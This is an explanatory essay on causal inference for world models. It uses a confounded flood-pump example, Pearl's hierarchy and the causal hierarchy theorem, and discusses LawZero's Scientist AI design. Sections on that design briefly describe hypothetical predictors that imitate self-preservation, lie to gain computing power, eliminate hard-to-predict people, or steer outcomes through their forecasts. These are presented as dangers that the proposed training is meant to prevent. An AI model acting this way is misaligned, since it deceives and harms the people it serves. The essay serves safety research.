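# Can a purely predictive world model answer the what-if questions that planners ask?

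## What a planner asks, and what a predictive model learns

A world model predicts how some part of the world will develop, and a planner can consult it before acting. A planner is a person or program that compares possible actions by their predicted results and picks one. Engineers build world models for robots and driverless cars, among other things. The term is loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models.

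A planner needs to know what would happen if it took a particular action. Much of the data available for training a model is passive, meaning that the learner recorded what happened without choosing or changing anything. Statisticians and economists were debating whether the effects of actions can be predicted from such data long before anyone trained a video model, and the difficulty appears even in an example small enough to work by hand.

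### A city and its flood pumps

Suppose a city has pumps that drain its streets. Heavy rain falls on half of all days and light rain on the other half. The operators look at the weather and run the pumps on 90% of the heavy days and 10% of the light ones. Over 2,000 days the results come out like this:

| Rain | Pumps | Days | Days with a flood | Flood probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | On | 900 | 360 | 0.4 |
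| Heavy | Off | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Light | On | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Light | Off | 900 | 90 | 0.1 |

The pumps halve the chance of a flood in either kind of weather. But suppose the city's log has a column for the pumps and a column for floods, and none for rain. A forecaster who learns from that log finds 365 floods in the 1,000 days with the pumps on, and 170 floods in the 1,000 days with them off:

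P(flood | on) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.365

P(flood | off) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

Both forecasts are correct. Someone who hears the pumps running, and knows nothing else about the day, should put the chance of a flood at 36.5%, because running pumps are a sign of heavy rain. A planner who treats the two forecasts as the effects of running the pumps and switching them off will switch them off and expect floods on 17% of days.

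That is not what the city would get. Switching the pumps off does nothing to the weather, so half the days still bring heavy rain. Writing do(on) and do(off) for setting the pumps from outside, whatever the operators would have done:

P(flood | do(on)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

P(flood | do(off)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

The city flooded on about 27% of days under the operators, but it would flood on 45% if the planner acted on its reading of an accurate forecast. A longer log would not help, because two million days of data would only give the same two fractions more precisely.

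Rain is a confounder here, because it influences both the action taken and the outcome. If the log had recorded the rain, the planner could have computed the second pair of numbers from the log. Confounding can also make a harmful action look beneficial. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that doctors prescribe mostly to patients with a certain symptom. Only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop the symptom, so the patients who take the drug are mostly people who would have lived anyway. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. But if everybody took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it.

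### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three kinds, each with its own notation, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

An observational question is about which things tend to occur together. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases in which x happened to occur, such as the 0.365 above. An interventional question is about what would happen if someone did x, and Pearl writes the probability of y in that case as P(y | do(x)). A counterfactual question, in the strict sense, is about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, if the pumps were off last night and the streets flooded, would they have flooded with the pumps on? P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have followed x, given that x′ and y′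 actually occurred. Here, "what-if questions" means both interventional and counterfactual questions.

Many writers use "counterfactual" for any hypothetical. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) uses it for a planner's question about what would happen under one action instead of another. In Pearl's scheme, that question is interventional as long as the planner has not yet acted. As a rule of thumb, interventional questions look forward and counterfactual ones look back (*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, 2026). The distinction matters because answers at one level of Pearl's hierarchy do not in general settle questions at the next level up, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove.

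### Structural causal models

A structural causal model gives the do-notation an exact meaning. It is a set of equations that express each variable as a function of its causes and of chance. The pump example needs only three equations. Let R be the rain, X the pumps and Y the flood, and let U<sub>R</sub>, U<sub>X</sub> and U<sub>Y</sub> be independent random numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

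- R ← heavy if U<sub>R</sub> < 0.5, otherwise light
- X ← on if U<sub>X</sub> < 0.9 (in heavy rain) or U<sub>X</sub> < 0.1 (in light rain), otherwise off
- Y ← flood if U<sub>Y</sub> < q(R, X), otherwise no flood

Here q(R, X) is the flood probability from the last column of the table. The arrows mean that rain helps determine the pumps, but changing the pumps does not alter the rain. In general, a model M consists of background variables U, the variables V that the equations determine, the equations F, and a probability distribution over U.

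The intervention do(on) replaces the second equation with X ← on and leaves the others unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model, M<sub>x</sub>. The deleted equation described the operators' habits, so the weights on heavy and light rain return from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. This calculation assumes that replacing one equation doesn't change the others. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) makes that stability part of what it means for an equation to be structural, but it is an assumption about the world and can be false.

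A strict counterfactual takes more work. Suppose it rained heavily last night, the pumps were off, and the streets flooded. Pearl's method has three steps. The first, abduction, uses what happened to narrow down the background variables. The streets flooded, so U<sub>Y</sub> was below 0.8. The second step, action, sets the pumps to on, and the third, prediction, runs the flood equation again with the same U<sub>Y</sub>. With the pumps on, the streets flood only if U<sub>Y</sub> is below 0.4, and half of the range from 0 to 0.8 lies below 0.4. So the chance that pumping would have prevented this flood is 0.5.

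Now suppose, with everything else unchanged, that in heavy rain with the pumps on, the streets flood when U<sub>Y</sub> is *above* 0.6. (Perhaps pumping sometimes forces water back up through the drains and causes floods that would not otherwise occur.) The probability of a flood in those conditions is still 0.4, so every forecast and every result of an experiment on the pumps stays the same. But of the range from 0 to 0.8, only the part between 0.6 and 0.8 now leads to a flood with the pumps on, so the chance that pumping would have prevented last night's flood rises to 0.75. Even someone with perfect answers to all the interventional questions about the pumps could not tell from them which of these two models is right.

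This is where the idea of identifiability comes in. Models that predict exactly the same passive data are observationally equivalent. Pearl's 2009 survey calls a quantity Q identifiable, given a set of assumptions A, if any two models that satisfy A and are observationally equivalent also agree on Q:

P(M<sub>1</sub>) = P(M<sub>2</sub>) implies Q(M<sub>1</sub>) = Q(M<sub>2</sub>)

In other words, the data distribution and the stated assumptions together determine a unique answer, and the only remaining problem is to collect enough data. Whether an effect is identified therefore depends on the assumptions as well as the data. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), a recent paper on video models for planning, makes this dependence explicit. It defines its model as an approximation of P(Y | X = x, A = a), the distribution of outcome videos given a scene and an action, and then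 assumes "standard identifiability conditions" so that this equals the distribution under intervention. That assumption fails for the flood log.

### Which questions planners need answered

Planners mostly ask interventional questions. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, describes planning as comparing P(Y | H, do(A = a)) across the candidate actions a, where H is everything the planner has observed so far. A model doesn't necessarily learn this quantity just because it takes the action as an input. The flood forecaster took the action as an input, but it learned P(Y | H, A = a), which equals the interventional quantity only under further conditions. *AnyGoal* (2026) points out that a model can even fit the log while ignoring the action, if the people or programs behind the data nearly always respond to a situation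 in the same way. The model then ends up predicting what usually happens next.

Real plans also run over many steps. A city facing a week of storms has to choose pump settings for every day, and running a pump hard on Monday may leave it out of service on Wednesday. So the planner wants P(y | do(x<sub>1</sub>), …, do(x<sub>n</sub>)) for a fixed sequence of actions. More often, the planner wants P(y | do(π)), where π is a policy, a rule that picks each action based on what has happened so far. Pearl and Robins (1995) studied a version of this problem in *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables*.

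A confounded model can be wrong at every step of a sequence. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a toy example of a shop whose manager makes unrecorded errors that affect both the day's order and the day's profit. On logged days with empty shelves and no order, the average profit is 0.1. If an outside intervention sets the order to none on a day with empty shelves, the expected profit is 0.82. The gap carries over to whole policies. With each later day's profit discounted by a further 10%, the manager earns a total of 1, while an automated rule that bases each order on the stock level alone earns 8.2. A planner that simulated the future with the logged probabilities could not detect this difference.

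Strict counterfactuals come up after something has gone wrong. New Orleans flooded three times in July and August 2017, and the city hired a contractor to find the root causes. ABS Group (2018) reported that pumping capacity had been at 45–70% of its design level, and that many catch basins and drain lines were clogged, undersized or otherwise compromised. Whether the same streets would have flooded on the same days with every pump working depends on those particular storms and drains, so an average over storms would not answer the question. Courts ask such questions too. Pearl's 2018 paper cites the "but for" test in civil cases, under which a defendant is to blame if the injury would more likely than not have been avoided but for the defendant's action. The two pump models above, with their values of 0.5 and 0.75, would lead to different verdicts on an operator who left the pumps off, though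 no experiment on the pumps could distinguish the models.

Learned world models can miss this distinction. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) considers a recorded drive in which a red car comes out of a side street. The question is what the camera would have filmed had the driver accelerated. The usual method gives the model the new trajectory and the video from before the red car appeared, and the model generates a plausible drive with no red car. The method skips abduction because it never uses the later part of the recording, which is the only evidence that the car was there. This doesn't matter for choosing a manoeuvre in advance, because a planner at that moment could not have had that evidence either, but it makes the answer useless for working out who was at fault in a collision.

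### What "purely predictive" can mean

People who call a model purely predictive may mean that it learned from passive data, that its training rewarded only accurate prediction, or that the finished system has no goals and returns probabilities for questions without preferring any outcome. These three properties often go together, but each can occur without the others. A system with the third property is a predictor, while a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others is an agent.

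A model trained only to predict can still learn from interventions. Resani and Shi save the complete state of a simulator and run it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. The state, context and random noise are the same in both runs, so any difference between the two futures is the effect of the action. They train their model to predict that difference, which the flood log does not contain.

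Passive data can also produce a system that acts. Behaviour cloning trains a program on demonstrations to choose the action the demonstrator would have chosen. Some newer robot systems look more like planners because they first predict a future and then infer the action that goes with it, but Yu proves that under ideal training on the same demonstrations they learn exactly the same policy as plain cloning. Confounders cause problems for cloning too. A program that cloned the pump operators from a log that didn't record rain would learn only that the pumps run on half of all days. If it ran them on half of days, chosen at random, the city would flood on about 34% of days, against 27% under the operators it copied.

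Training a model only to predict also doesn't guarantee that it will have no goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a language model trained to predict the next word of human text may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. They propose training a "disinterested" predictor differently, so that the consequences of releasing a prediction never feed back into the training. Such a predictor can forecast an agent's behaviour without becoming an agent itself.

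The flood forecaster is purely predictive in all three senses, but having no goal about whether the city floods doesn't make it more useful to the planner. Its forecasts are honest and well calibrated, yet its numbers for the pumps are still 0.365 and 0.17.

There are three competing views of what a planner can get from a purely predictive model. Bengio and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation LawZero or its academic partners, argue that a predictor without goals is enough, because it can forecast the consequences of actions while people or explicit code do the choosing. Pearl and others who work on causal inference hold that no amount of passive data can settle what-if questions without added causal assumptions. A more demanding view is that a useful model has to experiment. Yu supports this view with a family of two-action environments in which every learner limited to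 passive data does worse than the best action in at least one case, while a single informative intervention can remove the shortfall. The LawZero view is mainly about goals and the other two are about data, so one can accept the case for a predictor without goals and still think that somebody has to run experiments.

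## The view that a predictor without goals is enough

The case for relying on a predictor without goals starts from an analogy with physics. The law of gravity predicts where an apple will land, regardless of who is under the tree. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI system could likewise have an arbitrarily deep understanding of the world and no preference about how things turn out. They would ask it whether a drug will treat a lung disease or whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions. Planners ask such questions, so the view is about planning as well as safety. LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing a design called Scientist AI from this idea.

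A planner has a practical reason to want a predictor without goals, since anyone who can bias the predictions it relies on can choose the planner's action. For example, a flood forecaster with a stake in keeping the pumps running could get that result by slightly changing two numbers.

Fornasiere and colleagues split agency into the actions open to a system, its goals, and its intelligence. They want a highly intelligent system with few actions open to it and no goals. They define a goal as a preference between outcomes that are otherwise equal. A chess engine has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns accurate probabilities has no goal, but it would acquire one if its makers gave double weight to one class.

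### From text to probabilities

A model has to learn much of what it knows from text written by people who had their own purposes and were often wrong. LawZero therefore plans to rewrite the training data before training starts. It would enter direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a record of which source claimed what, and when. If a consultant wrote in a report that pumping halves the risk of floods, the data would record only that the consultant wrote this, which is true even if the consultant was wrong.

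Whether pumping halves the risk becomes a latent variable, which the system has to infer because it doesn't appear in the data. Bengio and colleagues require the system, whenever it explains why somebody made a claim, to consider whether the claim is true as part of the explanation, alongside other factors that might include the consultant's interest in selling pumps. A web full of pages asserting that the Earth is flat would then teach the system about the people who write such pages, without necessarily making it assign a higher probability to a flat Earth. A user who wants to know whether something is true, rather than what people would say about it, can phrase the question in the form used only for facts in the data.

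The hypotheses are structural causal models like the three-equation model of the pumps, but much larger. Nobody could write out an equation for every statement in English, so each hypothesis W is a computer program that takes the name of a variable and returns the equation for it. A prior distribution P<sub>0</sub> gives every program some probability before any data come in, and it gives short programs more than long ones.

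Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior. Writing D<sub>n</sub> for a dataset of n records:

P<sub>n</sub>(·) = P<sub>0</sub>(· | D<sub>n</sub>)

A causal model gains weight if it assigns the records a higher probability than competing models do. The dataset stays fixed throughout the training run. Later events, including responses to the system's answers, can only enter a larger dataset for a later run.

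No computer could work out P<sub>n</sub> exactly, so a neural network, Q, approximates it. Q takes a question y and a context x and returns a probability Q(y | x). Training minimises an objective that is zero when Q agrees with P<sub>n</sub> on every question and positive otherwise. Another component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might bear on the question, such as "it rained heavily that day". Q assigns probabilities to these, and averaging over several sets of them gives a slower but more careful answer. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer can safely be unreliable, since Q is neutral and evaluates whatever the Explainer proposes.

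Bengio and colleagues call this predictor honest in the narrow sense that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the kinds of model under consideration, not on what happens after it gives them. Such an answer can still be badly wrong. More computing power brings Q closer to P<sub>n</sub>, but how far P<sub>n</sub> is from the truth depends on the data and the prior.

### Training that ignores consequences

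A system that learns to predict accurately might still acquire the goal of making the world easier to predict. Bengio describes this danger in an interview recorded in April 2026 for the non-profit 80,000 Hours. A system rewarded for accuracy over its whole future could lie to people now to get more computing power later. It could also eliminate people because they are hard to predict. He proposes rewarding the system only for explaining data that already exist.

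The paper turns this into a rule that nothing in training, including the choice among saved versions of the network, may favour a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. Suppose a city trained ten flood predictors, followed the advice of each for a year, and kept the one whose year had the least flooding. This would break the rule because it selects for advice that leads to few floods, whether or not the predicted probabilities are right. The city could end up keeping a predictor that always exaggerated the danger. Keeping the predictor with the smallest errors over its trial year would also break the rule, because a predictor can reduce its errors by influencing what happens.

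The rule still lets the predictor learn about consequences. Training may penalise it for a forecast that departs from P<sub>n</sub>, but never because an event such as a flood occurs.

Bengio and colleagues also give the idea a mathematical form, which they call consequence-invariance. Take any reshuffling σ of the possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

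Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

If two futures are equivalent under the prior, the predictor must treat them alike. The paper proves that P<sub>n</sub> has this property. A half-trained network is not expected to have it, so the paper instead requires that a training step from one network to another be exactly as likely as the step between their reshuffled counterparts.

In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released prediction affects the odds. A predictor might use this to steer the number to +5. But swapping up and down everywhere is a permitted reshuffling, so any pull towards +5 on one side must come with an equal pull towards −5 on the other, and no consequence-invariant predictor can bring the number to +5 from every starting point. A predictor that steered the number towards zero would still be consequence-invariant, because zero is its own mirror image.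 They also concede that the property would be hard to check by testing a finished system from outside.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>, where R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and C<sub>bad</sub> is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof is short and assumes that C<sub>bad</sub> is finite. Nobody can compute either number directly, and the case for safety depends mostly on an informal argument that both are small. According to this argument, serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and nothing in the training rewards coordination.

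### How causal hypotheses yield what-if answers

Disinterest alone wouldn't get Scientist AI any further than the flood forecaster. The difference lies in its hypotheses. Each one is a set of equations, so each implies an answer to any question with do() in it, and the posterior averages those answers. In the simple case where the hypotheses exclude one another, the average is

P<sub>n</sub>(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>W</sub> P<sub>n</sub>(W) × P<sub>W</sub>(y | do(x))

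Two hypotheses fit a log of pumps and floods exactly. Hypothesis A is the true model from the example. In hypothesis B, the operators run the pumps on half of all days, chosen at random, and the pumps cause floods.

| Hypothesis | Flood probability under do(on) | Flood probability under do(off) |
|---|---|---|
| A: operators respond to rain, pumps help | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| B: pumps cause floods | 0.365 | 0.17 |
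| 90% weight on A, 10% on B | 0.239 | 0.422 |

With 90% of the weight on A, the averaged numbers are close to the true ones and the planner runs the pumps. It would do the same at any weight on A above about 46%. So a planner can often manage without certainty about the causal model. This matters because Scientist AI would average over rival theories and not look for an experiment to decide between them.

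The 90% can't come from the log, because the log leaves the weights where the prior put them. It has to come from the rest of the dataset, such as hydraulics textbooks, weather records and operators' accounts of when they switch the pumps on. This is a good argument for the view, because a system that has learned from a large part of what people have written is in a much better position than a forecaster with two columns of data. Bengio and colleagues also expect hypotheses about the world to get more weight than hypotheses about who says what, because they explain the data more compactly. For example, heavy rain last Tuesday can explain the pump log, the river gauge readings and the complaints to the council, while a model that treated each of these as a separate habit of speech or record-keeping would need a separate explanation for each.

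In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio suggests another source: records of any agent's actions and observations, and of what followed. He also expects a model of causal mechanisms to cope better with unfamiliar situations, because an action changes what the data look like but not the underlying laws. But the flood log is already a record of what some agents did and what followed. More records like it would help only if something else in the data showed why the operators acted as they did.

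Even with causal hypotheses, the neural network can still give wrong answers, because it has to learn what do() means rather than deleting and replacing equations. A proposed remedy is to include training questions written with do(), generated for example from fragments of causal models. The network should learn that a do() can change the probabilities of later events but not of earlier ones. For the pumps, do(on) should leave the probability of heavy rain at 0.5.

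Questions generated from causal models can teach the network what its hypotheses imply, but they provide no evidence about which hypothesis is true. This part of the design is also unfinished. The formal requirement covers only one intervention, the release of the predictor's own answers, and the authors acknowledge that statements with do() fall outside the formal language they define. In their March overview, Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring the system evaluates such training questions accurately is an open problem.

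### What the answers rest on

Whether the posterior favours a correct hypothesis depends on premises that Bengio and colleagues state. They assume that at least one hypothesis is correct, in the sense that conditioning the prior on it gives the true distribution. This is easy to grant, since a hypothesis can be a program of any length and every known scientific theory could be written as one. But it doesn't help much by itself, because the prior favours short programs exponentially. A correct model with a long description therefore starts with almost no weight, and only data can raise it.

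They also assume that the data are informative. Let O be the observable variables: everything that somebody might directly observe, plus everything one could deduce from those observations. The requirement is that, as the number of records n grows,

I(D<sub>n</sub>; W) → I(O; W)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. So the premise is that a large enough dataset contains as much information about the causal model as the observable variables can provide, which may not be enough to determine the model.

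The paper mentions models that no data could distinguish, such as one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one in which the pounds determine the kilograms. A planner probably wouldn't care which of those is right, but the two hypotheses about the pumps imply opposite actions. If they were the only hypotheses, and pumps and floods were the only observables, the observables would provide no information about which hypothesis is right. Both sides of the formula would then be zero, so the data would count as fully informative.

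If rain is also observable, weather records would soon count against Hypothesis B, which gives no reason for floods to follow heavy rain. Recorded results of experiments are observations too. How much the premise guarantees therefore depends on what O contains, and the requirement sets no minimum for that.

The remaining premise is that the past and the future share mechanisms. For every future variable there has to be a past variable with an identical causal equation. The system may revise its estimate of which equation is right as data come in, but the equation itself must stay the same. Bengio and colleagues have the laws of physics in mind, and for those the premise is hard to dispute. For the city, it means that rain and pumping must determine flooding next year in the same way they did last year. If the city replaces half its drains, an equation that takes only rain and pumping as inputs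 will no longer be right. The system would need an equation that includes the state of the drains, and past data in which the drains varied.

### What the authors leave open

The theorem about dangerous predictors measures danger using the posterior P<sub>n</sub>, not the truth. Whether P<sub>n</sub> reflects the relevant hazards is, in the paper's words, "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

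LawZero wants to use the predictor as a guardrail that blocks an action if it would raise the log-odds of some harm by more than a set threshold. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).) In the pump example, suppose the data had led the posterior to settle on hypothesis B. The guardrail would calculate that running the pumps raises the log-odds of a flood by about 1.03, when it actually lowers them by about 1.04. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the pumps. The predictor's answers would still match its posterior, and it would not count as dangerous by the theorem's standard, because that standard uses the same mistaken posterior.

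The analysis also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. It leaves situations where silence carries its own risk for separate treatment, and a city in a storm is one of them. It does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, hostile inputs, or the interaction of several predictors. It gives requirements for the step that rewrites the training data, but no finished algorithm.

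One of the objections the paper answers bears directly on what-if questions. Outside mathematics and formal science, nearly all the data consist of people's claims, so the system will have seen very few established facts about, say, city politics. It is therefore unclear why its probabilities should mean anything on factual questions there. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system gets practice in every domain, because each time it explains a claim it has to estimate the probability that the claim is true. They also expect the meanings of words to carry over from domains where facts are available.

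On this reply, the system will produce a probability for "pumping lowers the risk of floods", and training will push this probability towards consistency with its other probabilities. But a consistent set of beliefs about the pumps can still be false, as hypothesis B is. The paper presents its claims here as premises that need testing. Bengio (2025) raised a related worry in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about getting AI systems to report what they have worked out internally. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, he answered that the meaning of the latent statements might drift away from what the words normally mean. He had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out.

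### From predictor to agent

Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, writes that until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio replies that his earlier presentations put too much stress on the non-agentic part. Once an honest predictor exists, one can ask it how likely each available action is to achieve a user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and then choose an action based on the answers. For the pumps, one would ask for the numbers under do(on) and do(off) and choose the action with the lower number.

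Wiblin points out that critics had earlier made this same point as a complaint, because it seemed too easy to turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio accepts that doing this carelessly is dangerous. Neural networks always make some mistakes, and a program that searches hard for high-scoring actions may find actions that score well only because the predictor is wrong about them. He proposes training the part that chooses actions and the part that predicts harm together in one network, and keeping the choices away from questions where the harm predictions are uncertain. The July paper doesn't cover such agents, but LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement released with it, describes them as current research.

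LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working product. It plans to show its first products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), and they will first serve as guardrails on other companies' AI systems. Bengio said LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy as of April, and he was negotiating with governments for much more. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice, and fear that it may arrive too late to matter, given how fast the leading companies are moving and how much they are spending. Bengio's answer to the worry about time is to release rough versions early, even though the mathematical guarantees won't apply to them.

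He described two sets of experiments. In one, LawZero would train small models (fewer than 10 billion weights) from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and the rewritten data, giving up the guarantees in exchange for a more capable system. Both sets would measure honesty and general capability. A system could do well on both measures and still give a planner the wrong numbers for do(on) and do(off).

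## The view that passive data leave what-if questions open

Tests of honesty and capability could miss this error, because a model can be wrong about what the pumps do and still be right about everything in the log. Causal inference researchers regard this as normal. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe their subject as the science of the consequences of interventions, and say it requires assumptions that the study of associations does not. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright put it as "no causes in, no causes out". For decades the case for this rested mostly on examples, but in 2020 Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem.

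### The causal hierarchy theorem

The models considered here are all the structural causal models that share a given finite list of observable variables, each with finitely many possible values. A digital video qualifies because it has a finite number of pixels and colours. The models may contain any hidden causes, and the only restriction is that no variable can cause itself, directly or through other variables.

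Each model answers every question at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, where level 1 is observational, level 2 interventional and level 3 counterfactual. Write M ~<sub>i</sub> M′ when two models give the same answers to every question at level i. If M* is the true model, level j *collapses* to level i when

M* ~<sub>i</sub> M implies M* ~<sub>j</sub> M, for every model M

If level 2 collapsed to level 1 for the city, a forecaster could work out the effects of the pumps from any model that fits the log, even one whose equations were nothing like the real ones.

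The theorem is that the models with a collapse form a set of measure zero. Measure here is ordinary volume, in a space where models that agree on all counterfactuals count as one point. If a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability is zero that its observational data determine all the interventional answers, and zero that its interventional data determine all the counterfactual ones.

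For every model, there is another that fits the same passive data but predicts a different result for some intervention, and the proof shows how to build it. If the recorded variables are statistically dependent, the other model can have a single hidden cause produce all of them, so that none affects any other. In the city's case, some unrecorded condition would make the operators run the pumps and also make the streets flood. The pumps would have no effect on flooding, so the city would flood on 26.75% of days whatever the planner did.

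If the recorded variables are independent, the rival model must instead include an effect that the records don't show. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a treatment that half of patients receive. Half of patients recover, and the records show no correlation between treatment and recovery. In the rival model, each patient has two hidden traits, U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub>, both fair coin tosses, and doctors treat the patients whose traits match. Patients with U<sub>1</sub> = 1 recover with or without treatment. Those with U<sub>1</sub> = 0 and U<sub>2</sub> = 1 would recover if treated, but doctors never treat them because their traits don't match. Treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, but the records contain no evidence of this.

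Nor is the trouble always a missing column. Suppose three people each believe or disbelieve a rumour, and whoever passes it on garbles it 10% of the time. Either Xavier told Zoe and Zoe told Yann, or Yann told Zoe and Zoe told Xavier. Records of who believed what look exactly the same in both cases, even though they include everyone involved. But if somebody convinces Xavier that the rumour is true, the probability that Yann believes it is 0.82 if the rumour started with Xavier and 0.5 if it started with Yann. (The example is a dressed-up version of one in the same paper.)

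### Two models of one flood log

Hypothesis B, in which the pumps cause floods, is a rival of this kind to hypothesis A, the true model. It has no rain in it:

- X ← on if U<sub>X</sub> < 0.5, otherwise off
- Y ← flood if U<sub>Y</sub> < 0.365 (pumps on) or U<sub>Y</sub> < 0.17 (pumps off), otherwise no flood

A log without rain can contain only four kinds of day, and the two hypotheses give each kind the same probability:

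| Kind of day | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps on, flood | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1825 | 0.5 × 0.365 = 0.1825 |
| Pumps on, no flood | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.3175 | 0.5 × 0.635 = 0.3175 |
| Pumps off, flood | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.085 | 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.085 |
| Pumps off, no flood | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.415 | 0.5 × 0.83 = 0.415 |

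Now give the log to a Bayesian who starts with some weight on each hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data D are the prior odds multiplied by how much better A predicted the data than B did:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D | A) / P(D | B)

Each day in the log is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it multiplies the odds between them by 1. After 2,000 days, the Bayesian's odds are still the prior odds.

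| Prior weight on A | Weight on A after any number of days | Expected flood risk, do(on) | Expected flood risk, do(off) | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.267 | 0.366 | Run the pumps |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.323 | 0.254 | Switch them off |

Bayesian learning usually brings people closer to agreement. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will nearly agree after watching enough tosses, unless one of them started out completely certain. But two planners who start at 0.7 and 0.3 can read the flood log together for a century and still give opposite advice. The planner at 0.3 would switch the pumps off expecting floods on about 25% of days and would get them on 45%. A trial run of the pumps would separate the hypotheses, which no amount of further reading of the log can do.

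So the choice of prior matters a lot. An obvious candidate is a preference for simple models, like the one in LawZero's design. On this log, that preference favors the wrong hypothesis. Hypothesis A needs seven numbers (one for the weather, two for the operators and four for the floods), while hypothesis B needs three. If a hypothesis's weight halves with each extra bit of program, A gets only a third of the weight even if its program is just one bit longer than B's. That is below the roughly 46% at which the advice changes, so a planner with that prior and only that log would switch off the pumps.

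LawZero would use more than that log, and weather records would soon count against hypothesis B. But the theorem still applies to the longer list of variables, so some rival must remain. In one rival, the pumps do nothing, and the operators leave them off whenever something has blocked the outfall, which makes floods likelier whether or not the pumps run. This fits all three columns exactly, but only if blockages occur on 10% of heavy days and 90% of light ones. That pattern is rather odd, so most people would give this hypothesis very little weight. A milder version, in which the pumps help somewhat and blockages explain part of the difference on heavy days, is harder to dismiss.

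In general, adding records doesn't seem to eliminate rival explanations, but it can make them so contrived that a preference for simplicity starts to help. This may happen quickly for drains, where engineers know most of what matters, but it may not in medicine, where doctors choose treatments using facts about the patient that are never recorded.

### From experiments to counterfactuals

The other half of the theorem concerns somebody who has already done every possible experiment. Let X be a treatment and Y recovery, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let U be a fair coin that stands for everything else about the patient. Consider two equations for recovery:

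Y = U  or  Y = X xor U

Here "xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The table shows what happens to each kind of patient.

| U | Y = U: untreated | Y = U: treated | Y = X xor U: untreated | Y = X xor U: treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dies | dies | dies | recovers |
| 1 | recovers | recovers | recovers | dies |

Every column has one death and one recovery, so under either equation half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. A randomised trial of any size would show no average treatment effect, and no other experiment on X and Y could distinguish the equations.

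Suppose a patient received the treatment and died. If Y = U, then U was 0 and the patient would have died without the treatment too. If Y = X xor U, then U was 1 and the patient would have lived without it. The two equations give opposite answers for every other patient as well when the treatment decision is reversed.

In some models, experiments settle all the counterfactuals too, as when Y copies X the way a lamp follows its switch. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, work out broader classes of model in which every counterfactual has a unique answer, including a class with monotonic equations. Roughly, a monotonicity condition requires a change in U to push the outcome in the same direction whatever X is. The xor equation violates it, because U = 1 saves the untreated patient and kills the treated one. Without some such restriction, even a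 known causal diagram with no hidden common causes settles the interventional questions but not all the counterfactual ones.

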